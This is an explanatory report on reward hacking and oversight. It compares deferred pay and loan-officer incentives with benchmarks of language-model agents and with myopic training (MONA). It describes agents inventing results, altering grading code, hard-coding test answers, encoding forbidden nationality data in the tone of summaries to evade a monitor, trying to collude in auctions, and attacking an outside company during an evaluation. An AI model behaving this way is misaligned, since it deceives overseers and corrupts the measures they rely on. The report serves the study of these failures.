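The officer waits six years for her bonus in both cases. In the first, she can keep refinancing the loan until the bonus arrives. In the second, she knows that a colleague with no reason to protect her will soon examine the file, so she is better off reporting the problem before the handover. The remaining three years now help the bank because they give her colleague time to find anything she hid.

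Shortening her control of the record improves the long-run measure only if her bonus stays at risk after the handover. If the bank paid it on the day she gave up the file, she would only need to make the loan look healthy until then, and might even lend more carelessly as the date approached.

The successor also needs the right incentives. If the bank blames him for every loan that fails on his watch, he has a reason to keep hiding the problem. If it blames only his predecessor, he may declare healthy loans bad and take credit when the borrowers repay. An independent valuation at the handover would limit both temptations. Rotating staff still has a drawback, because a new officer knows less about the borrowers.

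Fannie Mae made its former controller head of internal audit, so he checked accounts that he had helped to prepare. Leon notes that the company had also kept the same outside auditor for about 35 years. A firm that wants an independent check of its record needs someone who neither produced it nor earns more if it stays unchanged.

### How often longer-term pay backfires

Longer-term pay seems to reduce misreporting more often than it increases it. Gopalan and colleagues found less manipulation of accruals to raise reported profits where executives waited longer for their pay, and earlier studies found fewer misstatements after companies adopted clawbacks. Neither result proves causation. Companies that adopt strong clawbacks, for example, often make other reforms at the same time, which may explain part of the improvement.

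The evidence for a complete reversal, in which a longer horizon leads to more gaming than a shorter one, is much weaker. Fannie Mae's executives had annual bonuses and pressure from investors as well as long-term targets, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the long-term targets. Pyzoha's experiment concerns resistance to corrections, not the decision to misreport. Chan and colleagues accept that clawbacks reduce misstatements, and the substitution they found could cancel the benefit for some companies without leaving them worse off.

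On this evidence, the reversal is uncommon in executive pay. It is most plausible where managers have unusual control over both the accounts and the people who check them, as they did at Fannie Mae. In most large companies, outside auditors, regulators and staff who might report wrongdoing make it harder for managers to keep the later figures false.

The exception may still be somewhat more common than the studies suggest, because restatements and abnormal accruals both come from the company's own accounts and miss manipulation that stays hidden. A better test would compare companies that defer pay for equally long periods but differ in who controls the accounts. If a record that executives can corrupt undoes the benefit of waiting, longer deferral should reduce misreporting less, or even increase it, where executives have more influence over the auditors.

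## What tests of language-model agents show

Researchers who test AI agents can choose how long a task is and which files the agent can change, whereas nobody can assign auditors to companies at random to see where managers misreport most. In two recent benchmarks, agents gamed more on longer tasks. But longer tasks are usually harder, and an agent that struggles to do a task honestly has more reason to look for a shortcut.

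### Longer chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had released by the end of 2025. Each agent had 15 minutes per task and could run commands and edit files in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. There were four kinds of task, each with six steps: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a data set from scattered files. In the data pipeline, for example, the agent had to clean the data, train a small prediction model and report how well the model performed on new data.

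Thaman scored honesty separately from success. One program recalculated the right answer, while another searched the agent's logged commands and file changes for exploits, so an agent could get the right answer and still count as cheating. In 31% of the exploits, the agent skipped required work, typically by inventing results. Another 24% used information that wasn't part of the task, and 19% altered the code or settings that measured the work. Invented results are false entries, like the salesperson's "delivery postponed", so the first and third groups together mean that about half of the exploits involved tampering.

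On standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training data as R1-Zero, but its developers then trained it mainly on examples to imitate instead of with reinforcement learning. Its exploit rate was 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). The difference fits the idea that training on outcomes teaches models to game, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

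Thaman varied task length by chaining together up to seven steps, with later steps needing the results of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. They jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly.

A longer chain would produce more cheating even if the agent were equally likely to cheat at every step. An agent with a 1.7% chance of cheating at each step would cheat at least once in about 3% of two-step chains, 8% of five-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains. A constant chance per step could explain much of the overall rise, but not a sudden jump at five steps or the levelling off afterwards.

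Thaman attributes the jump to how the grader checks the agent's work. In the first four steps, the agent can mostly check its own results, for instance by confirming the number of rows. In the fifth, the grader uses data or tests the agent can't see for the first time. Honest work is then less certain to pass, which makes a shortcut more attractive. If this is right, a hidden check can increase attempts to cheat while making them less likely to succeed.

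The explanation fits some of the tasks better than others. When the agent has to speed up a program, hidden tests already apply at the third and fourth steps, yet Thaman reports the same jump at the fifth. The overall trend was similar on a set of simpler tasks, with an exploit rate of 2.3% at five steps, although those tasks don't save their hidden checks for the fifth step.

The jump is also based on very few cases. Thaman ran five chains per length for each model, so one model's rate at a given length can only be a multiple of 20%. The 13 models ran 65 five-step chains in total, and 8.1% of those is about five chains. Thaman gives no interval for the trend, but a standard 95% interval for five cases out of 65 runs from about 3% to 17%. The jump could have disappeared if a few chains had turned out differently.

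### Protecting the files

The ordinary test environment followed common practice: the agent could open folders that held grading scripts and background data. Thaman also built a hardened environment with four protections and measured what each achieved alone:

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Unpredictable file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
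| Access only to the files the task requires | 4.1% |
| Protected grading files and strict output formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four protections, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 4.8 to 6.6). The protections worked slightly better together than if each had removed its share of exploits independently, in which case about 1.3% would have remained. Task success was 83.2% without protection and 82.8% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most agents that lost a shortcut must therefore have been able to do the work honestly, or would have failed either way.

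The restricted file access includes a simple version of a locked record. When an agent finishes one step of a chain, the test software copies the results the agent will need later into a folder it can read but not change, so the agent can't go back and adjust an early result to suit a later one.

If longer tasks are riskier because the record is open, these protections should matter more in long chains than in short ones. Thaman reports their effect only as an average over all models and tasks, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they do. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' rates on standard tasks, presumably because it comes from a different mix of runs.

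The detection rules may also have missed some exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and agreed with 47 of the flags, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits. But finding none in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, nearly as high as the rate before hardening. If some agents in the hardened environment switched to exploits that the rules didn't recognise, the true improvement was smaller than 5.7 points.

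### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coding agents exploit an incomplete set of tests. It gave them 30 programming tasks, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked, which checked each feature separately. A second set, which the agents never saw, checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can combine two tables, while a hidden test might check that it can combine them, group the results and filter the groups.

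Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification, so a program that fully meets the specification passes both sets and has a gap of zero.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on small and large tasks alike, but the gap grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the gap's 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. The trend rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, or about 50 points from the shortest task to the longest. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

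The trend has an R-squared of 0.21, so program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide into separate pieces. Program length is also a rough measure of task length, since two agents can take very different numbers of steps to write the same program.

### How much of the gap is honest failure

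Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but much of it may come from unintended flaws in the programs. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues accept that this agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. Failures of this kind were common, and deliberate exploits were rare.

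One agent deliberately exploited its tests when it had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Its 2,900-line "compiler" stored the right outputs for the visible tests, and passed 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the fake.

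Honest failure also helps to explain why weaker models had larger gaps. An agent that can rerun the visible tests can fix its failures one by one, and even the weaker models passed nearly all the visible tests this way. They got no such feedback on the hidden tests, where the result depended on how well they had designed the whole program. Suppose two honest models each pass 98% of the visible tests, but the stronger one passes 80% of the hidden tests and the weaker one 50%. Their gaps are 18 and 48 points. Thaman's benchmark instead looks for exploits in the agent's behaviour, and there the models with the highest exploit rates included some of the most capable. OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest success rate and also the second-highest exploit rate.

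Human supervision did not eliminate the gap between visible and hidden test scores either. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, with a large public collection of tests available during development. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the 14.5-point gap arose because the compiler accepted faulty programs, a failure the public tests had never checked for. Fully autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, but the comparison favors the supervised compiler because about half of the hidden tests came from the public collection its developers had used.

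Improving the visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the tests required it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands.

A developer choosing a remedy needs to know whether the agent cheated or was not capable enough, though the customer gets a broken database either way. Hiding or protecting the tests can stop an agent from scoring well by memorising their answers, but it won't enable a weak model to design a working database.

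### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also prevent researchers from measuring how long a task an agent can handle. The nonprofit METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

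Its estimate depended on how it treated those attempts. Suppose an agent tries a long task ten times and succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. The table shows the success rate under each rule, alongside METR's actual estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
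| Discard the attempt | 40% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can understate what a model could have done honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust. The missing data fits the idea that long tasks encourage gaming, but those tasks are also among the hardest. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

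According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that attacked an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked rather than on stealing the answers.

### Separating length from difficulty

Difficulty alone can increase gaming. Thaman made a harder version of each step, with more data, more misleading files and tighter limits on time and memory. The harder versions offered the same opportunities for exploits, but the median honest solution took 23 tool calls (commands or other uses of software) instead of 12. Every model cheated more:

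| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The average exploit rate doubled on harder tasks that had the same number of assigned steps. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes complicated enough compared with the shortcut. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of difficulty, because the harder tasks also took the agents more actions and some had extra hidden checks.

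Extra time can also increase gaming when the difficulty stays the same, because the agent has longer to find a shortcut and reuse it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games and remembered the earlier ones. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three learned to cheat, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again.

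Suppose an agent has a 10% chance in each game of discovering a cheat, which it then uses in that game and every later one. On average, it will cheat in 26% of the games in a series of five and 60% in a series of 20, even though the later games are no harder than the earlier ones.

An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues had a similar result. Agents were given 43 tasks, each to speed up a small program used in AI training. They saw how fast each program ran by itself, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a visible speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after ten rounds of improvement, and by 58 points after 100. The tasks stayed the same, so greater difficulty can't explain the growth. Some of the growth may not come from gaming, since software that keeps the best visible score from 100 attempts will often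 keep a result that looks better than it is. Even then, the measured result matches the real one less well for the principal.

Comparisons between different benchmarks are much less informative. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents software projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. It found attempts to exploit the tests in 13.8% of 1,300 runs, counting even runs in which the agent only probed the tests. The tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) have planted shortcuts, and between 20.8% and 76.1% of solutions exploited them, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, though its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a rate of 0% on Thaman's standard tasks. The presence of an obvious shortcut and the definition of an exploit can evidently affect the measured rate more than the length of the task does.

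Rates in *BAITBENCH* also fell as the data sets grew, from 71% with 100 rows to 48% with 100,000. A larger data set may have made the honest approach more rewarding, since a prediction model usually learns little from 100 rows.

The evidence that protecting the environment reduces known exploits is therefore stronger than the evidence that length itself increases them. None of these studies varied the measurement delay. A direct test could have an agent finish a task and then spend 5 or 50 steps on easy, unrelated work before the grader reads its files. The agent could edit the finished files during the wait in half of the runs and only read them in the rest. If the longer wait increased cheating only when the files were editable, the cause would be the agent's access to the files, since the original task would be equally hard in every run.

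Even that experiment couldn't show the effect of the optimisation horizon, because the agents in these benchmarks had finished training and cheating earned them no reward that could change their later behaviour. To study that effect, researchers have to vary how far ahead rewards count while the agent is still learning, as Farquhar and colleagues did in Camera Dropbox.

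## Shortening the optimisation horizon instead

Myopic training relies on approval to encourage useful preparation. Farquhar and colleagues call the general method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In Camera Dropbox, they calculated the approval from a perfect solution to the game, and they also tested MONA on language models. Nobody has a perfect solution for writing software or judging loans, so a developer must get the approval for those tasks from another source.

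### Replacing results with a forecast

For an action on step i, MONA maximises

r(i) + A(i)

where r(i) is the immediate reward and A(i) is the overseer's approval, which stands in for all the later rewards. Suppose the email system opens by asking a customer what she needs. The question brings in no order, so its immediate reward is zero. Ordinary training credits it with the order that follows, while MONA credits it with the overseer's judgement that such questions tend to lead to lasting orders.

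In a post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues argue that a person's foresight is easier to control than foresight an agent learns from results, because training with a person's ratings favours only plans whose steps made sense to somebody. The agent can still do better than its overseer by working faster, or by thinking of a new approach and explaining why it would work, although inviting explanations also gives it more scope to mislead her. The overseer can spend thousands of hours researching an action before she rates it, but she must not wait to see its effects, because the agent could then once more earn approval by corrupting the result.

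Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can outperform imitation of an expert. Suppose an expert salesperson always opens with a discount and closes 60% of her orders, but would close 70% if someone first asked the customer what they needed. If approval equals the expert's chance of closing the order after each opening, the system learns to ask first. An agent trained with this comparison at every step earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. The proof assumes exact forecasts and perfect training.

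Between MONA and ordinary training lies an M-step version, which maximises

r(i) + γr(i+1) + … + γ^M r(i+M) + A(i+M+1)

With M set to 9, training credits the opening email with the rewards from the first ten emails, plus the overseer's forecast for the eleventh onwards. A larger M leaves the overseer less to predict but gives the agent more measured results to game. Step size matters in the same way, since a developer who treats ten emails as one action asks the overseer to judge all ten together. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided it is safely smaller than the step the agent would need to do unacceptable harm.

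### An agent that writes its own tests

In a coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to solve short programming problems in two steps. The agent first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model gave each test 1 point if it was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 otherwise. The copy's instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score.

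The agent therefore wrote the record that decided most of its reward. Suppose it can either write careful tests that score 0.90 and then a 150-character program that passes 90% of them, or write trivial tests that score 0.85 and then a 50-character program that passes them all.

| | Careful tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score for the tests | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Score for the program | 0.600 | 0.900 |
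| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.690 | 0.985 |
| Credit for writing the tests, myopic training | 0.090 | 0.085 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make it easier to write a program that passes. Myopic training slightly favours careful tests because the program's score no longer counts towards the reward for writing the tests.

Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. For each problem, they also had 10 to 20 tests of their own that did not affect the reward. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than myopic training but did worse on these held-out tests. They plot both results over the course of training but give no table of final scores.

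The gaming developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests had already narrowed. For a problem that involved capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, whereas the myopic agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested a list already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. The myopic agent sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that always returned the same value, while the myopic agent's programs kept improving.

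In an interview with co-author David Lindner, Filan (2025) questioned how much of this result came from the shorter horizon. If trivial tests are perfectly correct, they should score as well as careful ones, and myopic training would not favour either. Lindner replied that the model rating the tests probably also favoured fuller ones, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the rater a fair model of a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. Both agents had the same rater, so its preferences can't explain the difference between them, but they may explain why the myopic agent did so well. In the worked example, if the trivial tests scored 0.91 instead of 0.85, myopic training would favour them too.

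The team also had to weaken the model before training, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They used a prompt that described it as a bad programmer and asked for incorrect solutions. Farquhar and colleagues believe that this subtly changed what the agent tried during training.

### Hiding information from a monitor

The loan experiment gave the agent a reason to conceal information. The agent read an invented loan application, wrote a summary, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor, another fixed copy of the model, deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. Cash flow indicated the right decision in 70% of cases, while nationality indicated it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at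 most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above that limit, and its average penalty from the monitor was below 0.002. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, the agent's score fell sharply, which confirmed that it had been using the forbidden information. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The myopic agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. These results come from five training runs per method.

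The team also accidentally ran the experiment with the monitor's penalty reversed, so the agent earned points for discussing nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before they trained it, and that this shaped what it tried. If so, removing a monitor's score from the reward won't always prevent an agent from hiding information.

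A third experiment with language models was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, and eventually bid much as they did under myopic training. The researchers attribute this to problems with the training set-up. The result shows that a long horizon can make gaming profitable without the agent learning to do it reliably.

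### Six ways to decide what to approve

The coding and loan experiments used approval that did not depend on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct such approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each one to the email system's request for permission to edit the order book.

| What the overseer does | When the request earns approval |
|---|---|
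| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | If she would need the permission |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | If she can see how it would help |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a market where traders bet on the result | If the forecaster expects recorded sales to rise for any reason |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she obtains | If it leads her to relabel cancellations, even by mistake |
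| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | If the agent can relabel cancellations there |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | If the agent can relabel cancellations in reality |

The safest method is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments.

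A stronger forecaster makes more strategies available to the agent, but it can also lead the overseer to reward gaming that nobody intended to approve. If traders are betting on recorded sales, they may notice that systems with access to the order book tend to record more sales. They will then value a request for access highly, whether or not they know why it helps, and the overseer will base her approval on their valuation. In the last method in the table, the overseer sees the actual reward and credits each action with it, which recreates ordinary training.

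Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the fourth method in the loan task. They replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the model, which read the agent's summary and made a decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Although the agent still trained one step at a time, it learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy towards decisions based on nationality.

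Multi-step gaming returned because the approval now carried information from a later step back to an earlier one. The agent had no reason to influence its own later decision, but it could still influence the copy's. Simulated outcomes can be safer when the simulator ignores what the agent wrote, as it did with the shopping assistant's conversations, but here the decision depended entirely on the agent's summary.

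The team also used the copy to check whether the ordinary agent's gaming involved coordination between two steps. Early in ordinary training, a frozen copy could earn almost as much from the agent's summaries as the agent could, so the agent was mostly exploiting habits that the copy shared. By the end, the agent earned much more from its summaries than the copy did. It had learned to write signals in the first step that it could read in the second.

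### When the overseer is itself a trained model

A practical system would probably get its approval from a trained model, since people can't rate millions of actions. Heath made a first attempt at this in his small, non-peer-reviewed extension of Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to estimate the probability that an action leads to the intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability that it leads to tampering. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with a 70% chance of leading to the intended behaviour and a 20% chance of leading to tampering would get an approval of 0.5.

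| Source of approval | Tampered | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution of the game | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Heath's best pair of trained classifiers | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval did neither in the remaining 88.1% of games. Its average score under the designers' rules was −0.363, not much better than the −0.50 an agent gets for wandering until time runs out.

Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the agent that received exact approval, and most of his results come from single runs. The absence of tampering is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has few chances to cheat with two. Heath accepts this explanation and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. It would help to train an ordinary agent for the same 1,536 steps, because if it didn't tamper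 either, the absence of tampering couldn't be attributed to the learned approval.

Inaccurate approval could also do harm. When Farquhar and colleagues removed approval from Camera Dropbox, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but they were better at avoiding tampering than agents whose approval contained very large random errors. A developer with an unreliable overseer may therefore do better to lengthen the horizon slightly than to rely on the overseer's ratings.

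### What myopic training gives up

MONA does not prevent gaming that takes only one step. The shopping assistant needed just one false answer to sell a customer the wrong television, and a myopic assistant would have the same incentive to give it. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues suppressed this with the penalty for long code. A program that used 400 characters to store ten answers would lose 0.8 points, while an honest program of 150 characters would lose 0.3.

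Lindner argues that one-step gaming is easier to find and fix because the agent has fewer ways to deceive its overseer in one step than in ten. A long series of actions can also produce a situation the overseer doesn't understand, so the overseer relies more on the score and less on their own judgement. This argument depends on keeping the steps small. If an agent submits 10,000 lines of code in one action, its overseer has much the same problem as with a long series of smaller changes.

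A myopic agent also won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game initially looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would have disapproved of it. Winning at Go has an exact definition, so the measure matched the real goal, and myopic training would have lost a brilliant move without any benefit. Myopic training is easier to justify when the measure is poor and nobody can tell whether a surprising strategy is brilliant or harmful.

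Developers may be reluctant to shorten the horizon, because they will often see a lower score and no visible benefit. In both language-model experiments, the myopic agent earned less measured reward. A firm without held-out tests would have concluded that the ordinary coding agent was better.

Some readers of the post doubted that the method would produce useful agents. One asked whether an agent trained to operate a computer would just learn actions that impressed its judges. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, thought this unlikely for an agent less capable than a person. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, she can approve going back on the next step. He would also let her see the screen that appears right after each action. Seeing this outcome would prevent many simple errors, but the agent could then gain approval by altering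 the screen.

### Incentives that a short horizon leaves in place

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) challenges the whole idea of shortening the horizon. To forecast an action's value, an overseer must imagine what will follow, and the agent can gain by making that imagined future look attractive. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an AI system is writing a book, and its overseer rates the first paragraph by imagining the rest. She may picture a book of pro-AI propaganda and approve, either because it would persuade her or because she expects it to sell. Training would then reward the first step of a long and harmful plan, even with a horizon of one step.

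Lindner had earlier given Filan a partial answer to this kind of worry. He argued that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one at every stage, and that most strategies an agent is likely to stumble on will look strange to her. This argument is most convincing when the overseer understands the work. It is weaker for a system that can predict what she will imagine better than she can predict its actions.

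A mathematical version of the objection holds that the length of the horizon doesn't matter in itself. For any approval A(s, a) given to action a in situation s, a developer can define a reward

R(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ × max A(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is the highest approval available there. An agent that maximises this reward over the whole task will choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises approval. Take γ as 1 and a task with two steps. Suppose the email system's opening question has an approval of 8 and the best reply afterwards has an approval of 10. The question then earns 8 − 10 = −2 and the reply earns 10, which adds up to 8 again. If a request for permission has an approval of 5, its total is also 5 whatever comes next, so both agents prefer the question.

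The equivalence shows that MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from, but not that ordinary training with the same ratings is safe. The conversion subtracts the approval that an action makes available later, which ordinary training doesn't do. Developers need to prevent two kinds of failure. In the coding and loan experiments, agents received ratings for each step but still learned to game when training also credited those steps with later rewards. The frozen copy failed in the opposite way, because training was myopic but the approval depended on a result that the agent could influence.

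An agent may also pursue long-term aims that its training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues take this concern seriously and trace it largely to Ngo's post. An agent could reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to a plan. Myopic training gives it no incentive to do so, but may happen to favour agents that reason this way. Farquhar and colleagues don't expect this in every case, but they offer no guarantee against it.

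David Krueger and co-authors have also warned about incentives that survive myopic training, which could happen through selection between trained systems, among other ways. Suppose a firm trains 20 email systems myopically, runs them for six months and keeps the one with the highest recorded sales. If one system happened to gain access to the order book and relabelled its cancellations, it will probably be the one the firm keeps. No training step rewarded that plan, but the firm selected over a six-month horizon. If the firm bases its next generation of systems on that one, it will spread the behaviour. It can avoid this by comparing the systems on a record that none of them could edit.

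### Whether the advice has changed

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of their day. They reasoned that gaming was still rare enough to detect and correct, and that mistakes did limited damage. Shah wrote in the discussion of the post that "you probably don't want to use MONA". They kept this advice when they revised the paper to add the auction experiment and the check for coordination. They published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, after the core team had moved on to other projects. Heath's extension covers only Camera Dropbox, so it gives no reason to change the recommendation for language models.

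The conditions behind this advice have changed. METR has since found so much cheating by one public model that it could not measure the model's abilities reliably, and AI agents have attacked an outside company during an evaluation. These incidents make it harder to argue that gaming is rare or that its consequences are small. But investigators did detect them, and Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring before any move to myopic training.

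They made an exception for developers who use a monitor's verdicts as part of the reward. They argue that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. A developer who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures, and who doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all, may therefore need MONA sooner. That developer would be relying on evidence from two-step tasks and a small grid game. Farquhar and colleagues had tried more realistic settings, but struggled at the time to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. Shah expected this to have become easier.

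## Where the boundary lies

Whether a longer measurement delay helps depends on how fast the truth comes out compared with how fast the agent gains control of the record, and on whether the record is open or locked. A small model, created for this report with invented numbers, makes the comparison exact.

### A race between discovery and control

A loan officer skips the credit checks on a batch of loans, and her bank will decide on her bonus T years later. The truth comes out at a constant rate of a per year, so the chance that it is out by the time the bank decides is 1 − e^(−aT). She may also gain the power to corrupt the loan file, perhaps through a promotion or a borrowed password, and once she has that power, she keeps it and uses it. She gains it at a rate of b per year, so the chance that she still lacks it when the bank decides is e^(−bT).

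If the record is open, she can delete old entries as well as block new ones. The bank catches her only if the truth has surfaced by payday and she still has no control of the file:

P(open) = (1 − e^(−aT)) × e^(−bT)

If the record is locked, she can keep later bad news out of the file but can't remove what is already there. The bank catches her if the truth surfaces before she gains control:

P(locked) = a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)T))

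The fraction a/(a + b) is the chance that the truth surfaces before she gains control, and the rest of the formula is the chance that one of the two has happened by payday. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the truth takes two years on average to surface, and she takes ten years on average to gain control.

| Wait before the bank decides | Caught, open record | Caught, locked record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% | 38% |
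| 2 years | 52% | 58% |
| 3.6 years | 58% | 74% |
| 5 years | 56% | 79% |
| 10 years | 37% | 83% |
| 20 years | 14% | 83% |

With the open record, the chance of catching her peaks at T = (1/a) × ln(1 + a/b), which is 3.6 years here. A ten-year wait is hardly better than a one-year wait. More generally, waiting a little longer helps only while

a/(e^(aT) − 1) > b

The left side is the growth rate of the chance of discovery, relative to its current size. It is 0.77 per year after one year, 0.14 after three and 0.08 after four, so it falls below b during the fourth year.

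Long waits backfire when the record is open because, once she gains control, she can corrupt old entries too. The power to corrupt a record is not enough by itself to make them backfire, since she is equally likely to gain control in both columns. With a locked record, that power only limits what waiting can achieve, because in 17% of cases she gains control before the truth comes out, and no delay will catch her.

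Whether the bank deters her also depends on what she gains by skipping the checks. Suppose the bonus is $100,000 and skipping the checks saves her effort she values at $40,000, a benefit she keeps even if the bank catches her. She will do the checks if skipping them carries more than a 40% chance of losing the bonus. With an open record, the chance is that high only for waits of about 1.2 to 9 years, but with a locked record it is that high for any wait longer than about 1.1 years. If she valued the saved effort at $60,000, no wait would deter her with an open record, but a little over two years would be enough with a locked one.

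In this model, even a badly chosen delay saves the bank some bonuses, because paying at once would catch nobody. But the delay can still leave the bank worse off overall if false files are expensive enough. With a ten-year delay and an open record, she skips the checks just as she would if the bank paid immediately, and there is a 63% chance that she also controls the file by the end. The bank has bad loans either way, but after the delay it may no longer have an accurate list of them.

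### Audits help early and locks help late

A bank can respond by auditing more, which raises a, or by locking the entries. The table shows the chance of catching her if audits double the rate of discovery from 0.5 to 1:

| Protection | 1-year wait | 4-year wait | 10-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open record | 36% | 58% | 37% |
| Open record, twice the discovery rate | 57% | 66% | 37% |
| Locked record | 38% | 76% | 83% |
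| Locked record, twice the discovery rate | 61% | 90% | 91% |

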